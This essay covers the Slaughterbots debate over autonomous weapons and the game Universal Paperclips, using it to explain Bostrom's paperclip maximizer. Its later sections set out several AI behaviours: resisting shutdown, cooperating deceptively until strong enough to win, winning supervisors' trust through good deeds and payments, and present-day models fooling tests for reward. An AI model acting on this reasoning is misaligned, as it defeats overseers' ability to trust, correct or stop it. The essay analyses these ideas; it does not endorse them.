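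Readers of Boing Boing (2017), a blog about technology and culture with its own forum, knew that they were watching fiction, and several compared it with the television series Black Mirror. One who had worked on drones for pollinating plants thought that such machines were "entirely doable right now" with off-the-shelf parts. Another complained that a strong mosquito net would defeat everything in the company's catalogue, and someone joked that only tennis players and trout fishermen would be able to defend themselves. One reader objected that laws would do little against "the next Reich", but still wanted to ban the weapons because a dictator who needs fewer soldiers has fewer people who might refuse an order.

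### Scharre's objections and Russell's answers

In December, Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film in IEEE Spectrum. In the opening of his article, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he concedes that the film "works great" as propaganda but dismisses it as an argument for a ban. He didn't deny that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organize large coordinated attacks. He considered these "questionable, at best", and some of them fanciful.

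Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute wrote a point-by-point reply. He had already given Crowder his view on most of those points two and a half weeks before Scharre's article came out.

Russell conceded that the fictional salesman would naturally call his product unstoppable, but he knew of no defence that would stop a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and he thought that designers could shield drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly swarms might fight hostile ones, but a country would have to station them almost everywhere that somebody might attack. I think this kind of difficulty matters most, because few colleges could afford to protect every classroom as an army can protect a base.

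The disagreement about mass production was more important, because in the film terrorists get hold of weapons that armies have already built in bulk. Russell thought a wartime crash programme could produce such drones in less than two years. Scharre doubted that governments would want them as weapons of mass destruction. If he was right, governments would give up little by signing a treaty against mass production, but the treaty would also prevent little. Russell's case for a treaty depends on at least one government wanting to mass-produce the drones.

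Scharre and Russell disagreed less about terrorists than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre pointed out that terrorists could already get the underlying technology, and that a treaty between governments would not change this. Russell agreed that small groups would find it easier and easier to build a few autonomous drones, but he saw little reason for them to bother, since human pilots were still better and a few dozen drones would need only about as many pilots. Autonomy becomes necessary only when an attacker wants to launch tens of thousands. A gloomier writer in Lawfare thought that $10 million would be enough to develop a slaughterbot, that such weapons were inevitable, and that cities should start planning for them.

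Scharre ended the exchange in February 2018 with a reply that appears in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would respond. He mentioned recent attacks using 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

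### Drones and diplomacy since 2017

The war in Ukraine has tested part of this forecast. *Drones* (DSHR's Blog, December 2024) concluded that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, so that small groups and even individuals could afford them. This weakens Scharre's case that terrorists lack the means, though cheap piloted drones still don't let them attack on the scale that Russell feared.

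Drones still needed human pilots in battle in the summer of 2026. Choussat (2026) explains that a battlefield drone has to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, see through decoys and find the weak spot of an armoured vehicle, and that only humans could do this well enough. But Choussat thinks drones for indiscriminate mass destruction are easier to design. Russell made a similar point in 2017, when he said a slaughterbot would need to work only 90% of the time, or even half the time. Terrorists attacking a college have no troops of their own in the building and may not care whom they hit. That battlefield drones still need pilots is therefore weak evidence that the film's attacks are impossible.

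At the November 2017 CCW meeting, diplomats agreed to continue talks the following year. Russell called this a small victory because the CCW works by consensus and one country can block progress. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration that humans must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks, but it gained little support. Russell named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks. In 2021 the United States called for a "non-binding code of conduct" instead of a treaty (Russell 2022).

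In December of that year the Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. According to Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, it is set in a world where the weapons have spread beyond armies to other groups. Russell, who was by then giving the BBC's Reith Lectures, said that manufacturers were starting to make and sell the kind of weapon he had been warning about. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reith Lectures* reproduces his remarks.

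Searches found no account of where the Geneva talks stood in late 2026. *Warfare*, from September 2026, still treats as open the question of what restrictions to place on such weapons. Russell told Crowder in December 2017 that a ban within ten years was less likely than not, and that period has about a year left.

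## Universal Paperclips, October 2017

About a month before Slaughterbots appeared, the free browser game Universal Paperclips dealt with the other kind of danger, misalignment. The player acts as an AI whose job is to make paperclips. Nobody in the game intends harm, but the AI is so effective that it uses up the universe making them.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence might have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". It would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later explains that such a machine might come about if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

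Many people know a different version, which begins "Suppose we have an AI" and which Know Your Meme's *Paperclip Maximizer* credits to the 2003 paper. In it, the AI works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use. Neither point appears in the paper. The paperclips may not have been Bostrom's idea either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Wired that they probably came from an old mailing list, and that they sounded like something either he or Bostrom would say.

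The thought experiment rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and this skill doesn't determine which goal to have. A paperclip maximizer could understand that people hate what it is doing, but this would matter to it only if it affected the number of paperclips. Someone who thinks that understanding what is right makes you want to do it will reject the thesis. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than people at ethics, as far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he still thought its designers would have to give it good motives.

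The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give a machine many of the same reasons to act. Suppose an AI expects to make $N$ paperclips if it keeps running and $n$ if someone switches it off. Being off then costs it

$$N - n$$

paperclips, which is a reason to stay on whenever $N$ is larger than $n$. The subtraction works just as well if the AI is counting cured patients. Something similar is true of resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of an AI that turns all available matter into processors because its goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But a reason to stay on is not always a reason to fight. A weak machine that resisted its owners would lose and make fewer paperclips, so it would do better to cooperate until it was strong enough to win.

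Bostrom made a similar argument about changing goals. An agent judges its options by its current goals, so if it wants X, and wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. He thought this was partly good news, since a friendly superintelligence would also want to stay friendly. He ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help with other threats to human survival.

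Reddit users were discussing the paperclip maximizer years before the game came out. In October 2010 a user posted the LessWrong Wiki article on it to r/programming, where, according to Know Your Meme, the post got more than 460 points and 450 comments, with 88% of votes positive. In January 2015 a user of r/rational, a forum for fiction about characters who reason their way through problems, asked others how they would destroy the world if they were an escaped paperclip maximizer.

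### From one paperclip to the universe

The game opens with a button and a count of zero paperclips. Each press turns an inch of wire into a paperclip, which at first sells for 25 cents. The player sets the price, buys more wire, and can soon afford an AutoClipper, a machine that makes paperclips automatically. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares this part to Lemonade Stand, a 1979 game about running a small business.

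After 2,000 paperclips, human supervisors grant the AI points of trust, which it spends on processors or memory. Some points come from making more paperclips, but the targets keep rising. The strategy guide on the Universal Paperclips Wiki lists them as 5,000, 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and so on, each the sum of the two before. The AI therefore looks for other ways to please people. One project is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, named after a proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. It earns only one point of trust but unlocks good deeds that earn many more. A cure for cancer earns 10 points, world peace 12, an end to global warming 15 and a cure for male baldness 20.

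If that isn't enough, the AI can give its supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000, and the price doubles each time. Buying the last 15 points this way costs about $16.4 billion. At 100 points the player can release the HypnoDrones, and the game displays a message that all of Earth's resources are available for making paperclips. The player isn't told what happened to the people. Schmalzer points out that the screen shows only what is useful to the AI, which no longer includes people.

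Frank Lantz, the game's designer, told PCGamesInsider.biz in *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he had planned this betrayal from the beginning and that the good deeds were always going to be "a means to an end".

In the second stage, money disappears from the game. Harvester drones collect matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into paperclips. The player builds the drones and factories out of paperclips, and has to build enough solar farms to power them. Once the Earth's matter runs out, the AI can leave if it has 5 octillion paperclips (a 5 followed by 27 zeroes), enough computing power and a large store of energy.

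The last stage takes place in space. The AI launches probes that copy themselves, and each probe takes 100 quadrillion paperclips to build. The player decides how much of the probes' design to devote to speed, exploration, copying or protection from hazards. Some probes undergo "value drift" and abandon the goal of making paperclips. They become the Drifters, which fight the AI for the remaining matter.

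After the player defeats the Drifters and uses up all the matter in the universe, the Drifters' emperor offers the player exile in a new world. A player who accepts starts again with a small bonus. A player who refuses has to take apart the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory, then make the last 120 paperclips by clicking the button from the opening screen.

### Halfway at the edge of the Earth

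The final count is 30 septendecillion, or about $3 \times 10^{55}$. If a quantity starts at $N_0$ and doubles $k$ times, it reaches

$$N_k = N_0 \times 2^k$$

Going from one paperclip to the 5 octillion needed to leave Earth takes about 92 doublings, and reaching the end of the game takes about 92 more. A player who has just used up the planet is therefore halfway through the doublings but has made less than a billionth of a billionth of the final number of paperclips.

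The number of probes grows in the same way. A screen from late in the game, shown in 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, lists 2,385 launched probes with 77.6 octillion descendants, which amounts to about 85 doublings. At that point the AI has explored less than 0.007% of the universe. If the explored share doubled along with the probes, it would take only 14 more doublings to explore the rest. This is why a friend of Vice's reviewer saw only a row of zeroes for the explored percentage for so long, then watched it climb to 20% within hours and got rather emotional.

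In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Lantz said that human brains aren't really built to grasp exponential growth, and that a good clicker game lets people feel its weight. The game is less good at showing how reliable such growth would be, since players often choose the wrong upgrades and wait for hours or days. Wired's reporter got so stuck that Lantz told him how to cheat by adding memory through the browser. The reporter did so and went on to destroy the world in the game.

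### Wanting the number to go up

Paperclips have no use in the game except to make more paperclips, yet players want them. At first a player mostly wants to know what the next button does. But the buttons require either paperclips or the money or computing that come from making them. The player's curiosity therefore turns into a desire for more paperclips, and each upgrade brings the next one closer. The player has acquired a subgoal, much as instrumental convergence predicts, without ever deciding that paperclips are good.

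Schmalzer compares the result to the "machine zone", slot-machine gamblers' phrase for a trance in which they forget their worries and even their bodies. Lantz thought that something like this happens in any absorbing game. In an interview quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, he said that players are intelligent people, yet they become "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". Their absorption is a vivid demonstration but isn't evidence about machines, because people can close the tab after an evening, while Bostrom's superintelligence would have no other goal.

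The player spends hours acquiring processors and factories, but at the end of the game the AI can make a few more paperclips by destroying them. The Vice reviewer felt fear and grief as the panels vanished from the screen. The game has players imagine the danger from the AI's side, which few critics of Musk's warnings in July had been asked to do.

### Nine months and 450,000 players

Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, began the game to learn the programming language JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. He had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and spent time on the website Less Wrong, where people discussed the dangers of AI at length. His wife, Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the growth equations, and another game designer, Bennett Foddy, made the display for the space battles.

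Lantz announced the game on Twitter on 9 October 2017. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days and that most of them finished. The total later reached two million, according to 50 Years of Text Games. Slaughterbots had a similar number of views by late December, but the film is far shorter than the game, which takes even a fast player a couple of hours to finish.

According to Know Your Meme, users submitted the game to r/rational and r/Futurology in the weeks after its release. It also got its own subreddit, r/pAIperclip. Searches found no comments from the 2017 threads, so it isn't known how much of the discussion was about strategy and how much about AI, or what users thought they had learned.

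The surviving traces of the discussion are about strategy. Walkthroughs must have been popular, since an essay on Critical Video Game Studies describes a student who played with a guide from r/pAIperclip open in another tab. The guide was meant to get players through the game in under two hours and twenty minutes. A review on IncrementalDB also refers stuck players to the subreddit. But people who need help are the most likely to mention a guide, so these two pages are weak evidence of what everyone else discussed.

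Reviewers disagreed about the game's subject. A reviewer quoted in 50 Years of Text Games saw a parallel with capitalism, which the reviewer described as an intelligence that nobody can control and that is already subordinating human society to profit. Vice argued more broadly that markets, governments and media companies all tend to pursue their measured targets at the expense of their purpose. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* described playing as less like being an AI than like being an amateur researcher who lends an AI some processing power. When PCGamesInsider.biz asked Lantz whether the game was about consumerism, he said that all of those themes were there but that he wasn't trying to convey a specific message.

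These readings are compatible with Bostrom's. A company that maximizes profit and an AI that maximizes paperclips can both go wrong because someone chose a poor target. They differ in how easily people can correct them. A company needs workers and customers, who can leave, strike or vote for new laws. The AI in the game needs people only until it has 100 points of trust.

### What the game gets right

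Lantz sent an early version to Yudkowsky, who lost some hours to it. Yudkowsky told Wired that the AI in the game behaves strategically, because it builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready. "You just win," he said, and there is no long war against humanity, as there would be in most films.

This matches the argument about weak machines. While the supervisors can still withhold processors, curing cancer is the best way to make paperclips, so the AI looks helpful. Its goal doesn't change when it releases the drones. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is another good example, since the AI learns in great detail what people want and uses the knowledge to win their trust. Supervisors who watched such a machine do good deeds would learn very little about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

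In the game, an AI can simply build the HypnoDrones, and the player releases them by pressing a button. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might persuade people or develop technology they couldn't match, but whether it could is one of the main things sceptics dispute. A player may come away convinced that an AI with such a weapon would use it, without learning whether an AI could build one.

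The Drifters are another departure from Bostrom's thought experiment. His maximizer protects its goal, and a careful one would try very hard not to build trillions of probes that might stop sharing it. On the late-game screen, about 8% of the probes' descendants have drifted. Lantz may simply have needed an enemy for the last stage, but the result is clever. The AI has an alignment problem of its own because it has to give its probes trust in order to expand, just as its supervisors gave trust to it.

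The game also makes the original mistake look too simple. Its AI makes paperclips because that is its job, so a player could conclude that the designers should have chosen a better job. Yudkowsky described a stranger failure to Wired, in which the designers want something sensible but lose control of the goal as the system improves. The goal it ends up with is best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Choosing a better goal would not have helped if the system failed to learn it. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* reflects this version of the story in its new name.

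### Language models without a single goal

This may seem out of date to someone who uses a chatbot in 2026. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and then from feedback on their answers. Nobody writes one supreme goal into them. If a user asks for paperclips, a chatbot is more likely to clarify the request than to pursue it without limit.

Bostrom's paper gives this objection some support. He wrote that his argument about machines protecting their goals applies to a machine with a "definite, declarative goal-structure" and a clear top goal, but need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal. Language models may be more like humans in this respect. Bostrom also suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they meant by a request, and language models already do this fairly well.

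But a system doesn't need a single, written goal to pursue the wrong thing. Developers train language models on scores, as OpenAI did with its boat-racing system. For example, they may reward code that passes a set of tests. A model can earn that reward by solving the problem or by fooling the tests, and models in 2026 still sometimes do the latter. A model may interpret a request correctly and still have learned to pursue the score.

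Fooling a test shows that designers still make the kind of mistake Bostrom described, but it doesn't show that a language model would guard one goal forever or try to gather unlimited resources, let alone convert a planet. The argument that a model would try to stay switched on requires neither. A model stopped halfway through a long task will usually fail at it, so it could have a reason to avoid being stopped even if it would have a completely different task the next day.
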